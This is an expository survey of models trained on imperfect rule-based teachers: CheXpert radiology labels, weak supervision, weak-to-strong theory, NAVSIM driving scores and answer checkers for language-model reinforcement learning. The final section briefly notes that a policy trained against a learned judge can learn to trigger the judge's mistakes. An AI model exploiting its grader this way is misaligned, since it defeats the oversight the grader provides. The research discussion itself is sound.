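Chess engines improve their handwritten evaluations by searching ahead, so a model trained on their scores learns from the improved evaluations. Programs that label medical text don't search, so a model trained on their labels can correct their errors only by using the text itself and what it learned in pretraining. In 2019 a Stanford team wrote the CheXpert labeller, which marks findings in chest X-ray reports using phrase lists and negation rules. A year later, two groups trained language models on its labels. Both models corrected a few of the labeller's errors but repeated most. Further training on about a thousand examples labelled by doctors helped both models more than training on the labeller's output had.

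### How the labeller reads a report

Hospitals keep large archives of X-rays with written reports, but a model that reads images needs labels such as "pneumonia: present". Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, describe a program that produces these labels in three stages:

1. It searches the report's summary for phrases from lists that radiologists compiled, covering 12 abnormalities and medical devices such as tubes.
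2. It tests each mention against rules for uncertainty, then negation, then further kinds of uncertainty. The order matters because "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would otherwise match the negation rule for "exclude". If no rule matches, the mention counts as positive.
3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the finding positive. Failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and one negative mention makes it negative. A finding with no mention stays blank.

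A fourteenth label, "no finding", applies when no abnormality is positive or uncertain.

The program therefore tends to fail in two ways. If a phrase is missing from its lists, it leaves the finding blank. For example, it looks for "the heart" or "heart size" but not for "heart" alone, so it misses the enlarged heart in "heart is mildly enlarged". If the phrase is on the list but the negation has an unusual form, it marks the finding as positive by default. It therefore labels "No evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as positive for fracture. Both examples come from *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020). *ChexFract* (2025) adds that the program misses many fractures that radiologists describe with synonyms or in complicated sentences.

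The usual score for such programs is F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported findings that are correct) and recall R (the share of true findings that the program reports):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

On 1,000 Stanford reports, the labeller's average scores were 0.948 for detecting mentions, 0.899 for negation and 0.770 for uncertainty. *CheXpert++* (McDermott, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) cites a later test on 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, where the scores were 0.874, 0.565 and 0.470. The rules evidently worked better on the wording used at the hospital they were written for.

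These errors end up in the public image collections that use the labels. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), at least one of two experts disagreed with the label for 71 of 120 MIMIC-CXR images. In most of those cases the written report supported the expert, so the error came from converting the report into a label.

### One model, three sets of labels

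Smit and colleagues trained three versions of BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters: one on the rule-based labeller's labels, one on radiologists' labels, and one on the rule-based labels followed by the radiologists' labels. They tested each version on the 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, treating a radiologist's labels as correct.

| Labeller | Reports available for training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
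| CheXpert rules (teacher) | – | 0.743 |
| BERT, radiologists' labels | 1,000 | 0.705 |
| BERT, rules' labels | 190,460 | 0.755 |
| BERT, rules' labels, then radiologists' | both sets | 0.775 |
| CheXbert | both sets | 0.798 |
| A second radiologist | – | 0.805 |

CheXbert, the final model, is trained on the same sequence of labels, with two improvements. It starts from a version of BERT pretrained on biomedical text, and its training data include paraphrases of the radiologists' reports, made by translating them into German and back.

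The rule-trained student scored only slightly higher than the rules, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap widely. The student got only 8 more of the test's 9,618 labels (687 reports with 14 each) right than the rules did, while CheXbert got 131 more. The student got 14 more negative and 16 more uncertain labels right, but 22 fewer positive ones. Its lead looks larger in F1 because F1 gives each of the 14 observations equal weight, however rare.

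The rules' labels were still valuable. Without them, plain BERT did worse than the rules, probably because a thousand reports contain few examples of the rarer findings. The materials network of Jha and colleagues also needed many flawed labels before it could make good use of a few accurate ones. In the radiology work, biomedical pretraining and paraphrases reduced the need for the rules' labels. With both, a model trained only on the radiologists' labels reached 0.770, ahead of the plain BERT trained on 190 times as many reports.

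### Errors kept and errors corrected

Smit and colleagues list wordings on which the rules and the rule-trained student agreed or differed.

| Wording in the report | Correct label | Rules | Student of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cariomegaly" (misspelt, enlarged heart) | Positive | Blank | Positive |
| "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" (fracture) | Negative | Positive | Negative |
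| "consolidation cannot be entirely excluded" | Uncertain | Positive | Uncertain |
| "heart is mildly enlarged" | Positive | Blank | Blank |
| "pneumonia is completely resolved" | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| "interval removal of PICC lines" (devices) | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| "mild cardiomegaly" | Positive | Positive | Uncertain |

The student corrected the first three errors, kept the next three, and made the last one itself. The wordings it corrected closely resemble ones that the rules handle well. Most reports that say "no evidence of" something get a negative label, so the student learned the general pattern and applied it where one extra word had made the rule fail. It had less to generalise from for "heart is mildly enlarged", which radiologists probably write often but the rules miss every time.

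CheXbert labelled all three kept examples correctly after training on radiologists' labels. The examples illustrate the types of error but don't show how common each type is.

### A closer copy

McDermott and colleagues trained a similar model, CheXpert++, on single sentences. It matched the rule-based labeller on 99.81% of labels for sentences outside its training data. They showed a clinician about 500 of the disagreements without revealing which system had produced which label. The clinician preferred CheXpert++'s label in 60% of cases and the rule-based labeller's in 27%, and judged both wrong in 12%.

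The student and the rule-based labeller disagree only 0.19% of the time. If the student is right in 60% of those cases and the labeller in 27%, the student's accuracy is higher by about 0.33 × 0.19, or 0.06 percentage points. On 540 sentences chosen to cover every finding and label, the student inherited nearly all of the labeller's error, with the labeller right 71.6% of the time and the student 72.0%, a difference of roughly two sentences.

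McDermott and colleagues next picked the sentences CheXpert++ was least certain about and had the clinician label them. This took just over three hours and produced 1,086 training sentences. Training on them for one pass raised accuracy to 79.1%. Part of the gain reflects that clinician's habits, since the same person labelled the test sentences. The improvement was much smaller when measured against a second clinician's labels, and the two clinicians agreed only 78.2% of the time.

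### Labellers since CheXbert

General language models can label reports from a written instruction, without training on the rules. Dorfner, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Open-Source There Yet?*, compared several on 500 reports from Massachusetts General Hospital. The CheXpert rules scored 0.861, CheXbert 0.885 and GPT-4 0.975. CheXbert was far better than the rules on pneumonia (0.870 against 0.474) but far worse on enlarged hearts (0.424 against 0.758) and devices (0.570 against 0.856). Although CheXbert was trained on radiologists' labels from Stanford as well as on the rules' labels, it was not reliably better than the rules at another hospital.

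In *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, Abdullah and Kim (2025) fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters. It roughly matched CheXbert on the 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, scoring 0.901 against CheXbert's 0.905, while the rule-based labeller scored 0.886. These scores are averaged differently from those of Smit and colleagues, so the two sets aren't comparable.

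In *ChestPheNoT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in turn trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on CheXbert's labels for 22,000 MIMIC-CXR reports. The table gives F1 for findings that are present.

| Test reports | CheXpert rules | CheXbert (teacher) | Student, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.836 | 0.881 | 0.842 |
| MIMIC-CXR, different label scheme | 0.709 | 0.801 | 0.813 |
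| Another institution, different label scheme | 0.786 | 0.826 | 0.846 |

The student is worse than its teacher on the kind of report it was trained on and slightly better on reports from another institution. Only the first and last differences are statistically significant. The gain may not come entirely from CheXbert's labels, because a 72-billion-parameter model also helped prepare the data. It looked for a passage in the report to support each label, and Yu and colleagues dropped any label for which it found none. That filter could have removed some of CheXbert's errors, though Yu and colleagues still expect the remaining errors to limit the student.

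Testing a model on labels from the same source that labelled its training data hides the errors they share. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on GPT-4o's labels, then added a second training stage. The second stage helped in eight of nine comparisons with radiologists' labels. When GPT-4o supplied the test labels, the benefit was smaller, and one model showed none.

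A rule-based system can also distort a test when it helps determine the correct answers. *Who labels best?* compared labelling methods on 2,923 CT reports about blood clots in the lungs. A rule-based program scored 0.81, radiologists 0.92 and the best language models 0.98. Sending only the rules' failures to a language model gave 0.99. But where the rules had returned a valid entry for a field, the study used a fixed matching procedure to set the correct answer, and radiologists judged only the remaining fields. An error that passed the matching procedure would count as correct, which favours any system that keeps the rules' output.

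Language models are now also used to check older labels. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's labels with the existing labels of a large chest CT collection. The two sets agreed on 96.4% of about 440,000 labels, and radiologists adjudicated cases where they differed.

### Many noisy rules

CheXpert is a single carefully built program, whereas in weak supervision developers write many quickly written, unreliable rules and train a model on their combined output. *Snorkel* (2017) made the approach popular. Its users write labelling functions, short programs that assign a label or abstain, and the system resolves their conflicts before it trains a model. *Snorkel* argued that the trained model generalises beyond the rules and reported results close to those from large hand-labelled training sets.

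It is reasonable to expect some gain, because combining the rules averages away some of their errors if those errors are unrelated, and the model can also label cases on which every rule abstains. But the tests behind such claims often used clean data in a less visible way. Developers kept a validation set of correctly labelled examples, which they used to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

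In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) measured how much clean validation data matters on eight language datasets. With clean validation data, every method they tested was more accurate than the rules' labels. When the rules also labelled the validation data, the methods were barely more accurate than the rules' labels, and choosing settings at random worked about as well as using that data to choose them.

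Training directly on the full sets of clean validation examples beat the weak supervision methods in almost all cases. Ten to twenty examples per class were often enough to match one of the best methods. Finding names in text usually took more. On one dataset, direct training needed 400 clean sentences to beat the weak supervision methods, though that was only 0.3% as many as the rules had labelled. With as few as five clean examples per class, simply training on the rules' labels and then on the clean ones did about as well as the sophisticated methods.

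Smit and colleagues had used the same method for CheXbert. The model they trained on the rules' labels also fits the first finding, because they used rule-labelled reports to choose which version to keep, and it barely improved on the rules. Their results fit the second finding less well, because plain BERT trained on a thousand radiologist-labelled reports did worse than the rules.

*Stronger Than You Think* (2025) explains such exceptions by arguing that the critical results came from datasets that were too simple. Weak supervision does better on the five text classification tasks it proposes, which have many classes, very uneven classes or specialised subject matter. Chest X-ray reports have two of these properties, since their vocabulary is specialised and some findings appear in only a few percent of reports. A thousand reports therefore contain little evidence about a rare finding,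 and 190,000 imperfectly labelled ones can contain more. The paper supports using rules where clean labels are scarce, but researchers still need some clean labels to choose between models.

Zhu and colleagues also found that pretrained language models trained on a rule's labels tend to learn broader patterns in the language instead of the bare rule, which helps explain why a student can handle the misspelling "cariomegaly". Further training on examples that contradict the rule reduced the remaining bias.

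### When a student corrects wrong labels

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan give conditions for a student to outperform its teacher in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). They distinguish label correction, where the student is right about cases the teacher labelled wrongly, from coverage expansion, where the student is right about cases on which the teacher abstained.

Both effects depend on neighbours, meaning cases similar enough that a good classifier should treat them alike, such as two reports that differ in one word. The student has to give most neighbours the same label, and the cases it gets right must have enough neighbours among the others. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), which builds on this theory, states the second condition, called expansion, as follows. For two groups of cases A and B, every subset U that makes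 up more than a share q of B must satisfy

share of A that neighbours U > c × share of B that is in U.

A larger c means that the groups are more closely connected.

Suppose 1,000 reports describe a fracture, and the rules label 900 of them correctly (group B) and 100 wrongly (group A). Suppose also that c is 0.5 and the student labels 96% of group B correctly, which is 864 reports. The neighbours of those 864 reports make up more than 0.5 × 0.96, or 48%, of group A. If the student always gives neighbours the same label, it also labels more than 48 reports in group A correctly. Its total is then more than 912 correct, compared with 900 for the rules.

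Coverage expansion works in a similar way. Suppose the rules abstain on some further fracture reports, and the student gets a share t of them wrong. By the expansion condition, more than 0.5 × t of the 900 correctly labelled reports are neighbours of those errors, and the student must be wrong on these too. But it is wrong on only 4% of the 900, so t must be below 8%, provided that q is no larger than 8%.

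The published results are more general and allow the student to treat some neighbours differently, but they still require a student that doesn't fit every label. If the student matches the rules on all 1,000 reports, it must be giving different labels to neighbours, and it corrects none of the rules' errors. A large network can usually learn to match every label if it trains for long enough.

The theory also suggests why the CheXpert student kept some errors and not others. A report with the misspelling "cariomegaly" has many neighbours with the correct spelling and the correct label. Reports with the phrase "heart is mildly enlarged" are most similar to one another, and the rules mislabel them all, so c is small. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* traces the connection between such a group and correctly labelled examples to overlapping cases, which contain both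 a pattern the teacher can use and one it can't. A report with "cardiomegaly" in one sentence and "heart is mildly enlarged" in another would get a positive label, and the student could learn the second wording from it. How much it learns depends on the ratio of such reports to those with only the second wording.

CheXpert's blank label makes it harder for a student model to detect findings that the labeller misses. A Snorkel rule that doesn't recognise a phrase can abstain, which leaves the case unlabelled and lets the student model generalise to it (coverage expansion). CheXpert instead marks the finding as blank, and models trained on its labels learn blank as the correct answer, so a gap in its phrase list produces thousands of wrong training labels.

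### Strong students of weak teachers

In the best-known experiment on this question, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2. Their paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), reports that on language tasks GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between GPT-2's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reached when trained on true labels. Larger student models also agreed less with their teacher's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

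This is evidence against the view that a stronger model copies its teacher's errors more closely. But Burns and colleagues warn that a small network's errors may be unusually hard for a large one to imitate. Human errors could be easier to imitate, because a large model has learned much about how people think. Errors from handwritten rules are probably easier still, since they depend on a few visible words. CheXpert++ matched such rules on 99.81% of labels.

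In *Enhancing Disease Detection in Radiology Reports Through Fine-tuning Lightweight LLM*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) later trained a strong model, Llama 3.1-8B, which is about 70 times as large as BERT, on labels from NegBio, the rule-based program that CheXpert extends. They also trained it on reports labelled by GPT-4o for a second task. They tested it on 100 reports labelled by two people, one of them a radiologist.

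| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama, 3,000 rule-labelled reports | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Llama, 4,500 rule-labelled reports | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| NegBio rules (teacher) | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

At first, training improved Llama's precision and recall, and it outperformed the rule-based labeller. With more of the labeller's labels, Llama's precision kept rising and its recall fell, both towards the labeller's levels. The labeller misses about half of all findings, and Llama was learning to miss them too. Training on the labeller's labels alone gave a similar pattern, with F1 peaking at 0.66 after 5,000 reports and falling to 0.62 after 10,000.

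The learning rate mattered as well as the number of labels. With a rate 30 times lower, Llama reached 0.68 after training on 100,000 rule-labelled reports, so the lower rate preserved more of what it had learned before. With only 100 test reports, differences of a few hundredths are uncertain, and the best scores are slightly too high because Wei and colleagues chose the best settings using those same reports. They could not have used the rules' own labels to tell when to stop training, because a student model scores higher against those labels when it copies more of the rules' omissions.

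## Driving planners trained on a rule-based trajectory score

Many driving planners learn from both a rule-based score and recorded human driving, so the human examples might fill gaps in the rules. Models trained on the radiology labeller had only its labels and their own pretraining to learn from. The first version of the driving score had no rule for red lights, yet a planner trained on it ran almost no red lights. Imitating human drivers may explain this, but the test contained so few chances to run a red light that a planner without a camera also did well.

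### The NAVSIM benchmark

The benchmark in *NAVSIM* (2024) uses recordings of real driving. A planner receives images and other sensor data, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. It returns a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along that path in steps of a tenth of a second, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does.

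Rules then compute the PDM score. Its name comes from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same kind of score to choose its own paths:

score = collisions × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Each term lies between 0 and 1:

- Collisions is 0 if the car causes a crash with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- Drivable area is 0 if the car leaves the road.
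- Time to collision is 0 if, at any step, the car would soon hit something by holding its speed and heading.
- Comfort depends on limits for acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
- Progress is the distance covered along the route, as a fraction of what the PDM planner could safely cover, and cannot exceed 1.

A safe, comfortable path that makes 80% of the possible progress gets a score of (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. The same path would get 0 if it left the road.

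*NAVSIM* acknowledges that the score doesn't account for stop signs or traffic lights. The score also doesn't penalize the planner for being hit from behind, so what is behind the car has little effect on the score.

### How Hydra-MDP learns the score

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the planner that won the first NAVSIM competition in *Hydra-MDP*. They grouped 700,000 recorded paths into up to 8,192 typical ones, simulated each typical path in all of the roughly 103,000 training scenes, and stored the scores. This required up to about 840 million simulated paths.

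A network then learned to predict each part of the score for each path from camera and laser-scanner data. A later version uses cameras alone. The scoring program has the true positions of all road users, including where they go next. The network has only sensor data, so at best it can learn the average score given that data.

A second loss trains the network to imitate human drivers. If dᵢ is the distance between path i and the path the human drove, the target for path i is

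yᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²),

so paths close to the human's get most of the weight. *Hydra-MDP* calls the human drivers a second teacher, though their paths are direct measurements.

When driving, the planner picks the path with the highest value of

w₁ log(human-likeness) + w₂ log(collisions) + w₃ log(drivable area) + w₄ log(5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress).

A search over settings put w₁ between 0.01 and 0.1 and w₄ between 1 and 10. Even so, human-likeness can change which path is chosen. With w₁ = 0.05 and w₄ = 4, a path that is a thousand times less human-like loses about 0.35, as much as an otherwise perfect path that makes a fifth less progress. If two paths get the same rule-based scores, human-likeness alone decides between them. Ang, Yang and Wang (2026), who trained a separate network to predict parts of the score, report in *Adaptive-WAM* that such ties are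 common.

Learning the rules helped on the benchmark. Hydra-MDP scored 86.5 out of 100, while a planner that chose from the same 8,192 paths by imitation alone scored 80.9. With larger image networks, Hydra-MDP reached 91.0, above the 89.1 of the PDM planner, which receives true positions. Hydra-MDP's teacher is the scoring program, not the PDM planner, so this result doesn't show that it outdid its teacher. Li and colleagues also warn that NAVSIM's version of the PDM planner may contain errors.

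### The rules added in Hydra-MDP++

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hydra-MDP++*, looked at the paths their improved planner chose and found three faults that the score did not fully cover. The planner broke traffic rules, drifted from the centre of the lane, and made inconsistent plans from one frame to the next, which can make a car weave. They added four criteria:

- Traffic lights is 0 if the car crosses a crosswalk on red.
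- Driving direction checks that the car moves the right way along its lane.
- Lane keeping is 1 only if the car stays within 0.5 m of a lane's centreline throughout.
- Extended comfort compares the accelerations and turning rates in two successive plans.

The first three became training targets, but extended comfort did not, because it depends on two plans and can't be computed in advance for a single path. The table gives results for planners with a small image network. Transfuser and VADv2 imitate human drivers. Like Hydra-MDP++, VADv2 chooses from a fixed set of paths.

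| Planner | Lane keeping | Driving direction | Traffic lights | Extended comfort | Progress | Extended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | 67.6 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 95.3 | 78.4 | 77.8 |
| VADv2 | 66.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| Hydra-MDP++, original rules | 65.5 | 97.5 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 80.4 | 79.5 |
| Hydra-MDP++, added rules | 67.2 | 98.9 | 100 | 97.7 | 79.2 | 80.6 |

The added rules improved the behaviour they score but slightly reduced progress. With a larger image network, they raised lane keeping from 67.6 to 70.1 and driving direction from 97.8 to 99.1, so the gains are probably real, though modest. The larger network alone improved lane keeping by 2.1 points, more than the new rule did with the small network. The original Hydra-MDP, which also lacked a driving-direction rule, scored 98.3 on that criterion, so part of the 1.4-point gain may be ordinary variation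 between models.

Without the added rules, the student kept to its lane less well than Transfuser, which had learned only from people. Training on the incomplete score may have weakened the student's good human habits. But VADv2, the closer comparison, was only half a point ahead of the student, so most of Transfuser's lead may come from not being limited to a fixed set of paths.

The lane-keeping rule was questionable. It failed about a third of all paths, and even the PDM planner, which is designed to follow the centreline, scored only 66.7. In a later table that uses NAVSIM's revised rules, Hydra-MDP++ scores 94.4 on lane keeping and Transfuser scores 92.7, reversing their earlier order.

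### Why the missing traffic-light rule cost so little

Adding the traffic-light rule raised compliance only from 99.9 to 100. One plausible reason is that the student had already learned to stop at red lights by imitating human drivers. When a junction is empty, the original rules can give the same score for stopping at a red light and for driving through it, so imitation favours stopping. The progress term probably did little to reward running the light either. It measures progress against the PDM planner, which scored 100 on traffic lights, so a car that stops where PDM stops loses no progress points.

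However, the test could hardly have revealed a problem. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network scored 99.6 on traffic lights on the same set of scenes even though it received only the car's own motion and the navigation command, and so had no information about the lights' colour.

The choice of scenes probably explains this. NAVSIM's developers removed trivial cases by dropping every scene in which a car that held its speed and heading scored above 0.8. A car that stays stopped at a red light is one of those cases. The 99.9 therefore doesn't show that imitation made up for the missing rule.

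### Planners without human examples

Training a planner without human examples is a better test of what those examples contribute. Li, Chang and colleagues trained one, called ZTRS, on rule scores alone. Without a rule for consistency between successive plans, it scored 53.8 on extended comfort. Adding a penalty for inconsistent plans raised this to 77.2, and training the planner to imitate people instead gave 80.5. Human examples can therefore supply a behaviour that the rules leave out, and here they did so slightly better than a rule written for the purpose.

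Another version of ZTRS learned to imitate the single highest-scoring path in each scene, and its extended comfort fell to 18.5. Many paths score nearly the same, so the highest-scoring one can easily change from one frame to the next.

Leaving out whole groups of rules also did more damage than the omissions in Hydra-MDP++:

| Rules used to train ZTRS | Progress | Extended comfort | Extended score |
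|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

These results don't settle the question about traffic lights, because every version of ZTRS was trained with the traffic-light rule. A direct test would train a planner without that rule or human examples, then evaluate it in scenes where careless driving would mean running a red light.

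*TerraTransfer++* shows a student inheriting weaknesses from a different kind of teacher. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a driving policy by self-play, with one network controlling every vehicle in a simulator. Its handwritten rewards covered goals such as reaching a destination, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules. A second network learned to plan paths from the policy's driving, and a camera-based student then learned from that network.

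The student has the highest overall score of the camera-based planners in the comparison, but Xiong and colleagues note that its weak points mirror its teacher's. DriveZero-Scale, another planner trained without human examples, does better on both:

| Measure | Teacher | Student | DriveZero-Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 93.2 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| Staying on the road after a disturbance | 90.4 | 90.2 | 95.6 |

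The teacher receives the true positions of the road and other vehicles, so perception errors can't explain its low scores. The student most likely learned its small safety margins from the teacher.

Xiong and colleagues say that human examples remain useful for brake lights and hand signals, which the teacher's inputs don't include. The student's camera can show a cyclist's hand signal, but the student learns to ignore it, like the weather sensor in the braking example. NAVSIM's scores are better in this respect because they use other road users' actual movements. If a cyclist signals and then turns, the turn affects which paths count as collisions, so a student can learn the connection.

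### How NAVSIM changed its score

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced NAVSIM v2, with a score based largely on the one in *Hydra-MDP++*. Terms for traffic lights and driving direction now multiply the whole score, as those for collisions and drivable area do. The weighted average now includes lane keeping and extended comfort, each with a weight of 2, compared with 5 each for progress and time to collision. Other vehicles now react to the planner's car. A second stage starts the planner from slightly different positions, using computer-generated camera images, to test whether it can recover from its own errors.

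The new score also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This avoids penalising a car for briefly crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, for example. Cao and colleagues warn that it could also hide real failures, since human driving is not always safe. Human driving also influences the training of planners like Hydra-MDP++, so the score may not penalise a bad habit they copied from people.

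Results under v2 also need careful reading. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses separate names for scores from before and after a correction to this human filter. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports v2 scores on the original scenes without the second stage, a practice that Cao and colleagues discourage.

The revised rules caught faults that the old ones had missed. The PDM planner scored 99.9 for comfort under the first version, but on v2's harder scenes it scored only 36.0 for extended comfort in the first stage. The traffic-light test is still weak in v2, since a car that just holds its speed and heading scores 99.3 on it in the first stage and 98.0 in the second.

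### Omissions shared with the benchmark

The best planners now outscore the human driver on the original NAVSIM score, with 95.5 for *TerraTransfer++* and 94.8 for the human. The human scores perfectly on collisions, drivable area and time to collision, and loses points almost entirely on progress (87.5). *TerraTransfer++* makes more progress (96.9) but scores 98.9 on collisions and 92.2 on time to collision. It ranks higher overall because its gain on progress outweighs its lower safety scores.

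The human's perfect safety marks also result from how the developers chose the scenes. They removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, which excludes any time-to-collision failure, since that alone limits the score to 7/12, or 0.58. So the comparison doesn't measure how safely people drive or how the rules work in scenes where a human driver breaks them.

When a planner is trained and tested on the same rules, the test cannot detect failures that the rules leave out. Neither version of the score has a criterion for stop signs, so a planner could drive through every empty junction with a stop sign and lose no points. Imitating human drivers might prevent this, but the score would not show whether it had.

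Checks against other simulators help only partly. Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the v2 score and results from nuPlan, a simulator in which the planner keeps responding as the scene develops. But nuPlan also uses rules, and the comparison left out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan doesn't support them. They do not claim that the score predicts how a car would perform on real roads.

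## Learned verifiers trained on answer checkers and tests

The rules that grade language models often leave out more than the driving score does. A typical mathematics checker tests only whether the final answer matches a reference, so it gives full marks to a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a judge on such verdicts and found that it agreed more with people's assessments of the reasoning than with the verdicts themselves. This is probably because a wrong step in arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer, so the verdicts contain evidence about the reasoning. It is much less clear whether judges trained this way also learn to accept right answers that a checker rejects for their unexpected form. A model trained against a learned judge can also learn to trigger the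 judge's mistakes.

### How the checkers work

Developers use these checkers mainly for reinforcement learning. A language model, called the policy, writes several answers to each question, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer checker extracts the final answer, puts it in a standard form and compares it with the reference answer, either character by character or with an algebra program. For code, the checker runs the policy's code on unit tests, each pairing an input with the expected output.

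Answer checkers can reject a right answer in an unexpected form and accept a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. In an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the reference answer is π/4, and the rules reject the policy's answer of 45°. In one of the problems that Uesato and colleagues used, the policy has to find how many face masks a man needs for two days. It correctly works out six masks a day, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still arrives at the right answer, 12.

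Formal proof checkers such as Lean verify every step of a proof. But Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

### Error rates and the signal factor

Two rates describe a checker's errors. The false positive rate ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false negative rate ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that it rejects. If accepted answers earn 1 and rejected ones 0, right answers earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average and wrong ones earn ρ⁺. The difference is the signal factor:

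J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers (ρ⁺ = 0.1) and rejects 20% of right ones (ρ⁻ = 0.2). J is the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here J is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the policy gets 70% of the signal that a perfect checker would give. If J is zero, right and wrong answers are accepted equally often and the policy learns nothing. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers. These results assume that the checker's errors are random among right answers and among wrong answers.

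Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested three of them on four mathematics collections, treating GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. About 99% or more of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they rejected 7% to 14% of right answers, depending on the checker. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of right answers. Settings also affect how many right answers a checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

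Language models that judge answers often make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. Cai and colleagues found that, on 500 answers to mathematics problems, the rules wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none, while a language model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, including an empty answer box. These counts are out of all 500 answers, so they don't give ρ⁻ and ρ⁺ directly. If half the answers were right, J would be 0.79 for the rules and almost zero for the language model.

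### Does a judge of final answers ignore the reasoning?

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, to train two judges. Both are language models that read a problem and a solution and predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. For the outcome-trained judge, a program compared each solution's final answer with the reference and labeled every step correct if they matched and incorrect if they didn't. For the step-trained judge, people marked the first major mistake in each solution. The steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect.

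Across 913 steps from 162 solutions, the predictions of the judge trained on outcome labels matched those labels only 77% of the time but matched people's step labels 85% of the time.

This is partly because the judge never receives the reference answer. Its best prediction is the probability that a solution with the given text ends in the right answer. Suppose 5% of solutions with a wrong step reach the right answer by luck. A judge that can't work out the answer itself gives all of them about 0.05, including the lucky ones that the checker accepts. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that recognising correct steps is easier for the judge than computing the answer internally. A checker's verdicts do depend on the reasoning, because the reasoning produces the answer, whereas the braking simulator's labels contained no information about rain.

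Early steps account for some of the difference between 85% and 77%. If a solution goes wrong at step four, the outcome labels mark steps one to three as incorrect too. The judge scores step three without access to the later mistake, so its score is a forecast of success, which *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) calls a value. The test solutions probably enlarged this effect, since they came from problems that the policy usually got wrong. But Uesato and colleagues found similar results for the final step alone, so early steps don't explain the whole difference.

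Such forecasts can also score correct steps too low. If only 40% of solutions with three correct steps go on to reach the right answer, those steps get a score of 0.4. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes this underestimation as a general tendency of verifiers trained on outcomes.

The judge also improved the policies' reasoning. Each policy learned by imitating either human solutions or its own best solutions, which the checker or a judge selected. At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a judge chose among them.

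| Policy learned from | Choice at test time | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Answer checker | Outcome-trained judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome-trained judge | Outcome-trained judge | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
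| Human solutions | Step-trained judge | 14.1% | 3.5% |

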